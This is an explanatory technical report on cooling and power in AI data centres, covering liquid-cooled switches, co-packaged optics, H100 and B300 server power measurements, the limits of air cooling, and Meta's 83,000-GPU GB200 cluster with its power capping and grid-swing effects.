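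The volume of air is the harder problem. At 75 litres per second for each kilowatt, the 3.94 kW switch needs about 0.3 cubic metres of air per second. Its front is 13 cm high and 44 cm wide, so the air would have to enter at an average of 5 metres per second, about seven times the speed at the front of the 8 kW server rack. Sixty-four transceivers also block much of that opening. A rack of twelve such switches needs 3.5 cubic metres of air per second.

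### Liquid-cooled switches and Meta's IcePack

Makers began offering liquid-cooled switches as 102.4-terabit chips arrived. Electronics360's *Alpha Networks launches 1.6 T liquid-cooled switch powered by Broadcom TH6 chip* (2025) reported one such launch in October 2025. Nvidia sells the same 102.4-terabit switch in air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions. The liquid-cooled version is 8.8 cm high instead of 13.3 cm, weighs 33 kg instead of 52 kg, and tolerates a room at 40 °C. It typically draws 3.3 kW, 0.64 kW less than the air-cooled version.

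Only part of that saving is real. The air-cooled switch converts mains power to direct current internally, while the liquid-cooled one takes 48-volt direct current, converted elsewhere, from a metal bar at the back of the rack. If conversion wastes 6 per cent, that loss accounts for about 0.24 kW of the difference. The other 0.4 kW, roughly a tenth of the switch's power, is mostly fan power.

Nvidia says the liquid-cooled version is "fully" liquid-cooled, including the transceivers. It uses flat-topped transceiver modules without built-in heat sinks, so a cold plate in the switch can press against them. Removing 3.3 kW of heat takes less than five litres of water per minute if the water warms by 10 °C.

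Meta has built a whole rack of liquid-cooled switches, called IcePack. ServeTheHome's *Meta IcePack Liquid-Cooled Networking Rack from OCP 2025* shows it at the 2025 summit of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that Meta co-founded to share hardware designs. The rack held what looked like twelve 64-port switches, with liquid connections at the back. It also had fans, so some of its heat probably still goes into the room.

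A year later, Sunkad and Baldonado presented IcePack as Meta's first liquid-cooled network rack, which uses an OCP standard for its frame and power. Its IceCube switches each handle 102.4 terabits per second and come in two versions, one with a Broadcom chip and one with Nvidia's Spectrum-6. If twelve of them each draw as much power as Nvidia's own liquid-cooled switch, the rack uses about 40 kW, more than most server racks but less than one of Meta's GB200 racks.

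### What optics inside the switch package save

Once the fans are gone, the transceivers are the obvious place to save power. Signals weaken and distort as they cross the circuit board from the chip to the front of the switch, and a processor in each transceiver has to restore them. "Fully retimed" modules do this in both directions, while "transmit-retimed" modules do it only for outgoing data. Co-packaged optics go further by converting signals to light in the same package as the switching chip. *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* (2026) explains that this shortens the electrical path and so lowers the energy used per bit.

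Nvidia's typical figures for its 102.4-terabit switches put numbers on each step:

| Cooling | Optics | One switch | Rack of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Fully retimed modules | 3.94 kW | 47 kW |
| Air | Transmit-retimed modules | 3.20 kW | 38 kW |
| Liquid | Fully retimed modules | 3.30 kW | 40 kW |
| Liquid | Transmit-retimed modules | 2.79 kW | 33 kW |
| Liquid | Co-packaged | 1.96 kW | 24 kW |

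Among the liquid-cooled versions, the switch with co-packaged optics uses 41 per cent less power than the one with fully retimed modules and 30 per cent less than the one with transmit-retimed modules. StorageReview's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 Switch Series Unleashing 102.4 Tbps Switching Capacity* reports a much larger gain, "up to 3.5 times" better energy efficiency, which probably refers to the optics alone. The table is consistent with that reading. If co-packaging cuts the optics' power by a factor of 3.5 and leaves the rest of the switch unchanged, the replaced modules must have drawn about 1.9 kW, or 29 W each, which is plausible for modules with twice the bandwidth of the 18 W ones.

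For Meta's cluster, co-packaged switches with the same total capacity would draw about 5.6 kW for every two GPU racks instead of 11.1 kW. Over the whole site, that would free about 6 MW, or 4 per cent of its power, though the transceivers at the GPU end of each link would remain. The switches would also need liquid cooling, which the building does not supply.

Operators have reasons to wait before adopting co-packaged optics. Technicians can swap a failed plug-in module in a minute, but a fault inside the package may mean replacing far more of the switch. The IcePack shown in 2025 still used plug-in modules.

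Thürmer and colleagues, most of whom work at the photonics company Salience Labs, propose replacing electronic switches with optical ones that keep each light path fixed while a model runs. In their simulations of a 576-accelerator system, the optical switches improved energy efficiency by up to 119 per cent over a packet-switched network with a quarter of the full bandwidth between its layers.

Using less energy per bit does not necessarily reduce the heat from networking racks, because manufacturers can use the savings to fit more bandwidth into the same space. Nvidia's largest co-packaged switch is 22 cm high and combines four chips to carry 409.6 terabits per second. It typically draws 8.3 kW, as much as an ordinary rack of servers. Six of these switches would fill 30 of a rack's 42 units and give off about 50 kW of heat.

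## Racks of eight-GPU servers and the limit of air cooling

From 2022 to 2024, most GPUs in machine-learning clusters came eight to a server. Manufacturers still sell eight-GPU servers, now with newer chips. Each server gives off as much heat as an ordinary server rack, and a full-size rack has room for four or five.

### What one server draws

Nvidia's own version with H100 chips, the DGX H100, is 8U (36 cm) high and weighs 130 kg. Other manufacturers build similar machines around the same eight GPUs. Nvidia's design guide for DGX H100 clusters (Nvidia, 2023) gives a maximum power of 10.2 kW per server. The GPUs account for 5.6 kW of that, at 700 W each.

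Figures for similar machines give a rough breakdown of the other 4.6 kW. Vercellino and colleagues list 360 W for each of the two CPUs in their H100 nodes. The middle of ASHRAE's range for fans in dense air-cooled servers is 15 per cent. The rest goes to memory, network cards, drives, the chips that link the GPUs and losses in the power supplies.

| Part | Power at full rating | Share |
|---|---|---|
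| Eight GPUs | 5,600 W | 55% |
| Two CPUs | 720 W | 7% |
| Fans (estimate) | 1,530 W | 15% |
| Memory, network cards, drives, GPU links, power supply losses (remainder) | 2,350 W | 23% |
| Total | 10,200 W | 100% |

A rack of two such servers is rated at 20.4 kW, and a rack of four at 40.8 kW. Nvidia's basic cluster unit of 32 servers draws 326 kW whether it fills 16 racks or 8. Operators pack the servers tightly to save floor space and keep the cables short, since Nvidia allows at most 50 metres of cable between a server and its first back-end switch and recommends staying under 30.

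### What H100 servers draw in training

Nvidia's guide lists 10.2 kW as both the average and the peak power of a server, on the grounds that these machines run near their peak continuously. Measurements at the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory do not support that. For *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues metered one eight-GPU H100 server through the power strips in its rack. They trained an image classifier called ResNet with two batch sizes (the number of images processed at once), fine-tuned a system built on the 13-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, and ran programs designed to load the chips as heavily as possible.

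| Activity | Median power | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| ResNet, batches of 512 | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Llama 2 | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test, GPUs only | 7.97 kW | 78% |
| Stress test, GPUs and CPUs | 8.43 kW | 83% |

Training ResNet with larger batches made the server hotter but took about a fifth of the time and used 30 kWh instead of 123. Training Llama 2 drew almost as much power as the GPU stress test, so few real workloads are likely to push this server much beyond 8.4 kW.

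The Brookhaven data came from one server in one laboratory, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, therefore combined them with readings that a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, had submitted to an industry benchmark. The combined data cover nine training runs on up to 64 servers. The highest average was 7.79 kW per server, 76 per cent of the rating, and the highest single reading was 8.76 kW.

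They then fitted a formula to the data. For language models, it gives a server's average power in kilowatts as

average power = 1.86 + 6.89 × log x ÷ (5.11 + log x)

where x is the number of arithmetic operations the server does in each training step, and the logarithm is to base 10. The first term is the idle power. The second flattens out as the work grows, so raising x a hundredfold, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, lifts the result only from 7.1 to 7.2 kW. For cooling, this means that a rack training a large language model gives off roughly the same heat whatever the model's size. On four runs that they had not used for fitting, the estimates of energy use were off by 5 per cent on average.

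Neither team metered the parts of the server separately, but the totals give a minimum for the power drawn by everything other than the GPUs. Eight GPUs at their full rating draw 5.6 kW, so the other parts drew at least 2.3 kW of the 7.92 kW during Llama training, or 29 per cent. In the combined stress test they drew at least 2.8 kW, or 34 per cent. If the GPUs ran below their rating, these shares were higher. The other parts take a larger share of the power when the server is idle. The H100s that Vercellino and colleagues measured idled at about 73 W each, which would leave 1.3 kW of Brookhaven's 1.86 kW for the rest of the machine.

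The rating allows 4.6 kW for those other parts. If the GPUs ran close to their limit in the stress test, the other parts account for nearly all of the gap between 8.4 and 10.2 kW. Part of the gap is probably fan power, because the rating has to cover fans running at high speed in a hot room, whereas Brookhaven supplied air at about 24 °C.

Training energy is often estimated from the rated power of either the GPUs alone or the whole server. Across the nine runs, the first method had an average error of 27 per cent and the second 37 per cent. For a facility with 2,500 servers training one model for 90 days, Newkirk and colleagues' formula gives 49 GWh, compared with 68 GWh from the servers' rated power.

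Power also fluctuates within a run, because GPUs pause together while they exchange results. For a cluster of 80,000 GPUs, Newkirk and colleagues estimate swings of about 24 MW within 20 milliseconds, or 300 W per GPU. Swings that fast are a problem for the electricity grid, but heat sinks take seconds to warm up, so they even out the swings before the heat reaches the air.

### Newer chips in the same kind of server

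The B200 and B300, the two GPU models that followed the H100 in these servers, are rated at 1,000 W and 1,100 W respectively. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) at the University of Chicago measured how much of that power each chip used. They read the power sensor of one GPU in each server 20 times a second and assumed that the other seven drew about the same.

Power draw ranged from 36 to 97 per cent of the rating. The B200 reached 97 per cent and the B300 reached 95 when classifying images with a vision transformer, which spends its time on a few very large matrix multiplications. The B300 reached only 36 per cent with ConvNeXt, an older type of image model that needs many small computations, because the chip sat idle between them. Eight B300s would therefore draw 8.4 kW running the vision transformer and 3.2 kW running ConvNeXt. At 8.4 kW, the GPUs alone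 would give off as much heat as the whole H100 server did in Brookhaven's stress test.

Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts four B300 servers in a standard rack at about 56 kW, or 14 kW per server. The GPUs in each server are rated at a total of 8.8 kW, which leaves 37 per cent of the server's power for other parts, down from 45 per cent in the H100 server. Nvidia says some data centres will need to put fewer servers in each rack.

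Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki list the B300 at 1,400 W instead of 1,100 W. The higher figure probably applies to directly liquid-cooled versions, since the survey associates the chip with liquid cooling. If so, the cooling method partly determines how much power the maker lets a chip draw.

### Why air runs out

A 40 kW rack needs 3 cubic metres of air per second if the air warms by 11 °C, enough to replace the air in a 30-square-metre room every 25 seconds. Nvidia's planning rule for H100 servers, at least 157 cubic feet per minute for each kilowatt, gives the same result. The front of one server measures 36 by 48 cm, so air has to enter it at an average of more than 4 metres per second, compared with 0.7 metres per second for a rack of conventional servers drawing 8 kW.

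Moving more air through the same server sharply increases fan power. Doubling the speed of the air between the fins of a heat sink requires about four times the pressure. Fan power is pressure multiplied by the volume of air moved each second, so it rises eightfold. If the fans in a 10.2 kW server use 1.5 kW, moving 25 per cent more air takes about 3 kW, 50 per cent more takes 5 kW, and twice as much takes 12 kW, which exceeds the power of the original server. The fans also add heat, which takes still more air to remove.

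This cubic rule applies inside each server, where the designer has to cool hotter chips. Stacking four servers in a rack does not make their fans work harder, since each server draws its own air from the aisle. The rule also applies to the large fans that supply the room if the operator pushes more air through existing ducts.

Designers can slow the air down by making the server taller, which leaves room for bigger fans and heat sinks. This is largely why the DGX H100 is 8U high. *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions*, a brochure from the server maker Supermicro, lists a liquid-cooled server that fits eight of the hotter B300 chips into 4U. A rack holds eight of these servers, for a total of 64 GPUs, while four air-cooled servers would provide 32.

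If a chip's case can run 40 °C hotter than the air, a 700 W chip needs a thermal resistance of at most 0.057 °C per watt, and an 1,100 W chip needs at most 0.036 °C per watt. Taller heat sinks lower this resistance, but lengthening the fins helps less and less, because heat has to travel along the metal before the air can absorb it, and the tips of very long fins are barely warmer than the air.

A heat sink can remove more heat when the air entering the server is cooler, but the operator has to supply it. Nvidia allows a maximum inlet temperature of 30 °C for a DGX H100. The maximum drops to 25 °C above 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) and to 20 °C above 5,000 feet (about 1,500 metres), as in Denver, because thinner air has less mass to carry heat away.

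Noise also limits air cooling. Nvidia rates one DGX H100 at 98.7 decibels with its fans at 80 per cent, and says that 106 is possible. Doubling the number of servers adds 3 decibels, so a row of 32 reaches about 114. The US workplace-safety institute NIOSH, whose limits Nvidia quotes, recommends no more than eight hours at 85 decibels or 15 minutes at 100. These limits are only loosely comparable with the server's rating, which describes the total sound it emits, because what a technician hears also depends on distance and on echoes in the room. Nvidia calculates that earplugs and earmuffs worn together reduce the noise by only about 18 decibels in practice. Faster fans would be much louder, since a common engineering rule adds about 15 decibels each time a fan's speed doubles.

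### Why published limits differ

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey of data centres and networks, puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kW per rack, beyond which the airflow needed becomes impractical. It gives no calculation, but an estimate for an ordinary room with a raised floor gives similar numbers. If each rack has one perforated tile in front of it, 60 cm square and half open, and air rises through the holes at 7 metres per second, the tile delivers 1.26 cubic metres per second. That is enough to cool 17 kW if the air warms by 11 °C, or 25 kW if it warms by 16 °C.

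The second temperature rise is realistic for these servers. Nvidia lists an airflow of 1,105 cubic feet per minute for a DGX H100 with its fans at 80 per cent, and that much air warms by about 16 °C when the server draws its full 10.2 kW. Nvidia's planning rule is for the room to supply 45 per cent more than this airflow, which leaves a margin for leaks and air that bypasses the servers.

The choice between rated and measured power matters about as much. Together, the two choices nearly double the air that a planner thinks a rack of four H100 servers needs:

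| Power of the rack | Air warms by 11 °C | Air warms by 16 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Rated, 40.8 kW | 3.1 m³ per second | 2.1 m³ per second |
| Measured in Llama 2 training, 31.7 kW | 2.4 m³ per second | 1.6 m³ per second |

These choices also help explain a limit of about 35 kW, which falls between the other estimates. At the power drawn in Brookhaven's stress test, an operator who meters a full rack of four servers would report 34 kW, while one who adds up the servers' ratings would report 41 kW.

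Nvidia describes two DGX H100 servers per rack, or 20.4 kW, as the "practical maximum" in an air-cooled data centre, because both cooling and the electricity supply to each rack are limited. Three or four may be possible in a data centre designed for much higher density. Meta similarly budgeted 17.7 kW for each of its H100 racks, about what two of these servers draw at their busiest.

A room with four servers per rack needs full containment, with blanking panels in the racks and seals around the cables, and Nvidia strongly recommends a cold aisle at least 1.2 metres wide. Even with containment, two facing rows of ten 40 kW racks need 60 cubic metres of air per second. If the racks are 60 cm wide, a 1.2-metre aisle between them covers 7.2 square metres. Even if the aisle's whole floor were open, air supplied only from below would have to rise at more than 8 metres per second, so the aisle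 also needs air from the ceiling or the ends.

Operators can stay within the limit of air cooling by leaving gaps between racks. Nvidia gives the example of a cluster that produces 358 kW of heat in an area with 260 kW of cooling. Leaving an empty rack position between server racks raises the available cooling to 460 kW, so each rack can stay at 40 kW. The gaps take up floor space and require longer cables. They also lower the average heat load to about 20 kW per rack position when the empty positions are counted, even though air is cooling 40 kW in each occupied rack.

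Air alone can therefore cool a 40 kW rack of H100 servers, but only in a room built or rearranged for it. Cruzes's 20 to 30 kW is a fair planning limit for most existing rooms, but it understates what air can physically cool.

### Heat exchangers in the rack door

The highest figures for air cooling usually involve water close to the rack. In a rear-door heat exchanger, the servers' fans push hot air through a coil on the back of the rack, and chilled water in the coil absorbs the heat before the air reaches the room. The servers still need the same airflow, but the air leaves the rack cool enough to reuse, so the room needs less cold air from elsewhere.

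Brookhaven cools its H100 racks with water-cooled doors. Each rack holds five servers, for a rated power of 51 kW, and would draw about 40 kW if all five were training Llama 2. The doors receive water at 15.5 °C and keep the surrounding air at 23.8 °C. If the servers move as much air as Nvidia lists for its own model, their exhaust leaves at about 36 °C, and the door has to cool it by about 12 °C. Removing 40 kW of heat takes about 57 litres of water per minute if the water warms by 10 °C.

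The laboratory supplies 70 kW to each rack, 19 kW more than the servers' combined rating, which leaves about 27 per cent spare. Latif and colleagues conclude that a sixth server would fit within that supply, since six servers at the stress-test maximum draw about 51 kW. Lack of space is more likely to prevent this, because the racks have 42U and six servers would need 48U if Brookhaven's are as tall as Nvidia's.

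A rear-door heat exchanger can be useful even if it captures only part of a rack's heat. One that removes 80 per cent of the heat from a 40 kW rack leaves 8 kW for the room's cooling system, the load of an ordinary server rack.

Rear doors have drawbacks too. The coil resists the flow of air, so the servers' fans have to work harder. For racks that run hard all the time, Nvidia suggests "active" doors, which have their own fans and sensors, but these fans also use electricity. The door also takes up space needed for cables and power strips at the back of the rack, and the building needs pipes to every door.

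The water has to be cold because it must cool the air enough for servers to take in. Water at 15.5 °C requires a chiller in warm weather, whereas the latest liquid-cooled GPUs can be cooled with liquid supplied by the building at 45 °C. Much colder water could cause condensation, because ASHRAE's recommended range for data-centre air allows a dew point of up to 15 °C, and moisture condenses on any pipe or coil colder than the dew point.

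Rear-door heat exchangers reduce the heat released into the room but don't change how the chips are cooled. Air still has to carry the heat away from each chip, with the same heat sinks, fan power and noise, and this gets harder as chip power rises. Cold plates remove this constraint by transferring the chips' heat directly to liquid.

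## Meta's 83,000-GPU cluster: liquid-cooled racks in an air-cooled building

Cold plates take heat off a chip, but the heat still has to leave the building, and many existing data centres have no water pipes running to their racks. Meta had this problem when it put 83,000 liquid-cooled GB200 GPUs in five buildings designed for air-cooled machines. Ardestani and colleagues at Meta have published the fullest account so far of how an operator budgets power for a cluster of this size and what its engineers changed once the racks were running.

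The site has 60 main switchboards, twelve in each building. Meta's older plans allowed 2.5 MW of computing equipment per switchboard, which gives the site's nominal 150 MW. For this cluster, the planners raised the figure to 2.7 MW, or 162 MW in total, and left 0.3 MW per switchboard for cooling. Subtracting the network, storage, ordinary servers and some other overheads left about 118 MW for the GPU racks.

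### Where a 36-GPU rack's power goes

Meta's GB200 design, Catalina, splits each pod of 72 GPUs that work as one unit across two compute racks of 36. Nvidia's own version puts all 72 in one rack. Meta needed the second rack because one CPU can't connect enough network cards to give two GPUs the doubled back-end bandwidth. Meta gave every GPU its own CPU, so each tray holds two GPUs instead of four.

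This is the planners' budget for one rack, with each part scaled by how hard it typically works:

| Part | Power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 36 GPUs with their memory, 960 W each | 34.6 kW | 62% |
| 18 NVSwitch chips linking the GPUs | 9.4 kW | 17% |
| 36 CPUs with their memory, 100 W each | 3.6 kW | 6% |
| Network cards, transceivers, front-end switches, voltage regulators (remainder) | 5.1 kW | 9% |
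| Power supply losses | 2.2 kW | 4% |
| Drives and small circuit boards | 0.8 kW | 1% |
| Fans | 0.3 kW | 1% |
| Total | 56.0 kW | 100% |

The fourth row is a remainder because Meta keeps the power of several network parts confidential. Ardestani and colleagues say the GPUs account for more than 70 per cent of a rack's power, which is correct if the total is the 49.2 kW that Meta finally provisioned.

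The 56.0 kW figure lies between the provisioned 49.2 kW and the 72.1 kW that assumes full use of every part. It is 16.2 kW below the higher figure, and the planners' reduced power estimates for drives, switches and network parts can explain only about half of that gap. The 72.1 kW figure therefore almost certainly includes the GPUs at their full 1,200 W instead of 960 W, which adds another 8.6 kW.

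Depending on the per-rack total, 118 MW is enough for about 1,600 racks at 72.1 kW each or about 2,400 at 49.2 kW. Meta ended up with around 2,300 because the network switches had too few ports for more.

Higher figures for the same rack have also been published. Meta (2024) announced Catalina with a rack frame "capable of supporting up to 140kW". *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)*, a conference talk by Arnold and Bowman (2025), gives 93.5 kW for the first version that Meta deployed. Both figures are for the power that the frame and its supplies can deliver, so they are a poor guide to the rack's heat output. The 93.5 kW equals the output of 17 of the rack's 5.5 kW power supply modules. Cooling sized to that figure would be nearly twice what the rack was budgeted to need.

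### Two radiator cabinets for every compute rack

Cold plates cover the rack's GPUs, CPUs, NVSwitch chips, back-end network cards and transceivers. The first three account for 85 per cent of the 56.0 kW, and the parts that clearly give their heat to the air (drives, fans, power supplies and small boards) account for 6 per cent, so liquid takes between 85 and 94 per cent of the heat. At the provisioned 49.2 kW, liquid takes 42 to 46 kW and leaves 3 to 7 kW for the room's air, about as much as an ordinary server rack gives off.

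The liquid, a mixture of water and glycol, circulates in a closed loop between the compute rack and the two cabinets beside it, which hold pumps, a radiator and fans. Meta (2026) expects the liquid to last up to a decade.

Meta (2022) announced this method, air-assisted liquid cooling, three years before Catalina went into service, and forecast that rising chip power would force data centres towards liquid. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Plans Shift to Liquid Cooling for its Data Center Infrastructure* describes a smaller first version, with a radiator in the rack's rear door and a pumping unit in the neighbouring rack. The size of the rack limits the size of a rear-door radiator, and by 2025 Meta was using two whole cabinets.

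The radiators use little electricity. Meta budgeted 1.6 kW for the cooling cabinets of each compute rack, about 3 per cent of the rack's load. The fans inside the rack bring the total to 1.9 kW, just under 4 per cent, whereas fans take something like 15 per cent of the power in a dense air-cooled server. The difference comes from air speed, because fan power falls steeply as the air slows. Each radiator cabinet has to shed roughly 22 kW, which takes about 1.7 cubic metres of air per second if the air warms by 11 °C. Spread over the whole front of a cabinet, that air moves at about 2 metres per second, roughly half the speed at the front of a DGX H100.

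According to Meta, cooling the same hardware with air would also take a tray nearly twice the size.

Liquid inside a rack can leak. Arnold and Bowman describe sensors at the cold plates, in the trays, at the base of the rack, in the cooling cabinets and on the floor. A controller in each rack responds based on the leak's location and severity. It only reports a small leak, and a technician can swap the tray later. For a larger leak within a tray, it stops the coolant and puts the equipment on standby. If the rack's main pipework leaks, the controller also cuts the power.

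#### Seventeen kilowatts per cabinet

A pod's two compute racks and four radiator cabinets have a combined power budget of 2 × (49.2 + 1.6) = 101.6 kW, an average of 16.9 kW across all six.

Each of Meta's H100 racks holds 16 GPUs, has a power budget of 17.7 kW and is cooled only by air, according to Meta's account of a visit to its data centre in Altoona, Iowa. The liquid-cooled Catalina pod releases about as much heat per unit of floor area as these older racks, so a hall that can cool rows of H100 racks can also cool rows of Catalina pods.

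| | H100 rack | Catalina pod |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinets | 1 | 6 |
| GPUs | 16 | 72 |
| Power per cabinet | 17.7 kW | 16.9 kW |
| GPUs per cabinet | 16 | 12 |
| Computing per cabinet, in H100s | 16 | 29 |

The last row uses Meta's projection that a GB200 limited to 960 W does 2.4 times the training work of an H100. The building now holds fewer GPUs per unit of floor space than before, so almost all of the gain comes from better chips. The building could host these chips only because liquid carries their heat a few metres sideways before transferring it to the air.

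The compute rack draws 49 kW, but the room has to handle only about 17 kW per cabinet, so the rack's density is a poor guide to what the building can cool.

Lockwood, a specialist in high-performance computing, harshly criticises the arrangement as a reminder of what happens when an operator economises on the building. He argues that a building with a water supply would allow the six cabinets to be replaced by one. He is right that this would save floor space, but a single cabinet would mean giving up Meta's extra CPUs and network cards, and keeping them would require two. The saving may not have mattered much, because Meta's site ran short of electricity before floor space and the buildings already existed.

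A more serious drawback is that air-assisted liquid cooling loses most of the benefits of liquid cooling for the building. The radiators need room air cool enough to take heat from the coolant, so the building must still supply cool air on hot days, which in Altoona takes some water in the warmer months. Piping warm liquid straight to dry coolers avoids much of this. The building must also move as much air as it would if the air went through the servers, which is 7.6 cubic metres per second for a 101.6 kW pod.

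Other operators have made the same compromise. Microsoft (2025) uses standalone liquid-to-air units to put dense racks into its older data centres. Google has released a design through its suppliers but does not sell the units itself. *Introducing Brazos* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2026) describes three units, stacked in one cabinet, that cool an adjacent 60 kW rack and blow its heat into the hot aisle. Averaged over the two cabinets, this is 30 kW each, nearly twice Meta's figure, so the design suits only rooms with more spare airflow. Meta treats the method as temporary, and most of its newest AI buildings supply liquid to the racks.

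### Why Meta runs the chips below their rating

Meta's planners chose 960 W instead of 1,200 W to get the most training from a fixed supply of electricity. The quantity they maximised is

cluster output = (site power ÷ power per GPU) × speed per GPU

where power per GPU includes its share of the rest of the rack and of the network. Lowering the limit raises the first term and reduces the second. Ardestani and colleagues simulated large training runs at several limits and found this trade-off:

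| Limit per GPU | Speed of each GPU | Output of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

Cutting each GPU's power limit by 17 per cent, to 1,000 W, slows it by 5 per cent. The power saved can run about 15 per cent more GPUs, so total computing speed rises by about 9 per cent (1.15 × 0.95 ≈ 1.09). At 900 W, the chips slow down too much for the additional GPUs to make up the loss.

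Speed falls more slowly than power partly because a chip meets a lower power limit by slowing its clock, which also lets it run at a lower voltage and so saves more power. Memory bandwidth was the same at 1,200 and 1,000 W, although it dropped by 15 per cent at 800 W. Work limited by memory or the network therefore runs as fast at 1,000 W as at 1,200 W.

Meta settled on 960 W, slightly below the simulated optimum. At that limit the plan had room for 86,000 GPUs, against 74,000 at 1,200 W, and the planners put the gain in output at around 11 per cent. The rack budgets they used, 49.6 kW and 56.2 kW, give a smaller gain of about 9 per cent. (The 56.2 kW is a provisioned figure for chips at 1,200 W, and it has nothing to do with the 56.0 kW in the first table.)

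Measurements on older chips support the general pattern. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 training runs on up to 32 H200 GPUs, which are rated at 700 W and were capped at levels down to 200 W. The percentage of power saved divided by the percentage of speed lost, averaged over the caps, ranged from 1.10 to 2.67 across jobs, so on average power fell faster than speed in every job.

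Memory-intensive jobs did best because, under a power cap, the H200 slows its arithmetic units but not its memory clock. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, had a median of 1.43 in pre-training, compared with 1.27 across all training jobs for models that use every parameter for every token.

Meta's simulated figures give ratios of 3.3 for the cut to 1,000 W and 2.1 for the cut to 900 W. Both are well above 1.43, even though Meta also had mixture-of-experts models in mind. Part of the gap is expected, because removing the first watts slows a chip least and the H200 averages include very deep cuts. Colangelo and colleagues also warn against comparing ratios across generations of chip. Still, an operator training a dense model would be unwise to count on losing only 5 per cent of training speed.

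The calculation also depends on electricity being scarcer than chips. At 960 W, Meta would buy 12,000 more GPUs than at 1,200 W to get about a tenth more output. An operator with spare power but too few GPUs should run each one at the 1,200 W limit. Anyone waiting for a single job on a fixed number of GPUs would also prefer that setting.

A low power limit reduces the heat from each rack but not the total heat from the site, because Meta uses the saved power to run more racks.

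### What changed once the racks were running

After correcting for the power supplies' high readings, Meta's engineers found that a rack training a test model stayed within its power budget even with each GPU at 1,020 W. The planners had evidently been too cautious by about 60 W per GPU, or 2.2 kW per rack. Raising the limit to 1,020 W made training 2 to 3 per cent faster without changing the 49.2 kW provisioned.

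They could not go much further because the spare power was unevenly spread across the switchboards. The average switchboard had about 160 kW to spare, or roughly 100 W per GPU, but 13 per cent had less than 50 kW. In a synchronous training job the GPUs work in step, so the slowest one sets the pace and the fullest switchboard limits the whole job. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that such imbalances leave 5 to 10 per cent of the site's power unused. Moving some ordinary servers to other switchboards would help, but moving GPU racks would mean re-laying their optical fibre.

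Software can recover some of that unused power. Meta's Dimmer program averages the power draw of each switchboard or panel over seven seconds. When the average nears 97 per cent of the limit, Dimmer lowers the GPU power limits across the racks on that switchboard or panel, starting with the less important jobs. Spreading a cut evenly across a job's GPUs slows the job less. Taking 100 kW from a job of 10,000 GPUs reduces the power of each by 10 W, which hardly slows it, whereas taking it all from 1,000 GPUs reduces theirs by 100 W each and makes the other 9,000 wait.

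In a test, the engineers cut one device's limit by 22 per cent and started a demanding job on some of its servers. Dimmer lowered the GPUs in lower-priority jobs to their minimum limit, and those servers' power use fell by about 7 per cent on average. If a server loses contact with Dimmer, it returns to a safe preset limit. Dimmer added about 2 per cent to the cluster's output, on top of 10 per cent from choosing 960 W and 2 per cent from moving to 1,020 W.

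#### Cooling in summer

The plan allowed 300 kW of cooling for every 2.7 MW of computing. At full load that implies a PUE of about 1.11, which is good for an air-cooled building. The PUE is somewhat lower than it would otherwise be because Meta counted the radiator cabinets as computing load. Counting their roughly 3.7 MW as cooling would bring it closer to 1.14.

Ardestani and colleagues tracked the cooling power on one switchboard through the first ten months of 2025 and found that it briefly exceeded the planned level on summer days. The computers and the cooling share the same 3 MW switchboard, so each extra kilowatt used for cooling reduces the spare power Dimmer can give the GPUs by the same amount, and the cluster has the least room to speed up on the hottest afternoons.

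### Why training makes power swing

In each step of a large training job, every GPU processes its own share of the data, and then all of them exchange results before the next step begins. A GPU draws close to its power limit while processing and can fall almost to idle during the exchange. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that these drops can recur once or more a second or only every few tens of seconds, depending on the job. The ups and downs of the millions of unrelated small tasks in an ordinary data centre cancel out, but these drops do not, because every GPU pauses at once.

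Estimates of the size of the power swing vary. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a job on 50,000 H100s might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, a swing of 560 W per GPU. Newkirk's team estimated 300 W per GPU for H100s. The *EasyRider* figure is closer to a worst case because it assumes that every chip's power falls by 80 per cent at the same time. For Meta's 83,000 GPUs at 960 W each, an 80 per cent drop would be a swing of about 64 MW, and a 300 W drop would be about 25 MW. A fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW in a minute.

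The frequency of the power swings matters as well as their size, because a load that varies at the same rate as a natural oscillation in the grid can amplify it. Choukse and colleagues found that one large training job's power draw varied mostly at rates of 0.2 to 3 times a second. Long transmission lines have natural oscillations below once a second, and neighbouring generators can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5 times a second. Turbine shafts have faster twisting oscillations, from about 7 times a second upwards.

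It is less clear how much harm this has done so far. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2019 disturbance in which a 0.25 Hz oscillation (one cycle every four seconds) damaged generators hundreds of miles away. Choukse and colleagues, apparently discussing the same event, trace it to a faulty power plant in Florida and say it caused no serious disruption. They worry that a training cluster could produce an oscillation larger than the 200 MW one from that plant.

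*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, recorded power swinging every 2.5 seconds and mistook the computers' work cycle for an unstable grid. The review also describes a faster disturbance at a Meta facility, where the racks' power supplies interacted with the building's wiring and produced currents at 49 and 71 Hz. Those frequencies are 11 Hz below and above the grid's 60 Hz, as they would be if the power were pulsing 11 times a second.

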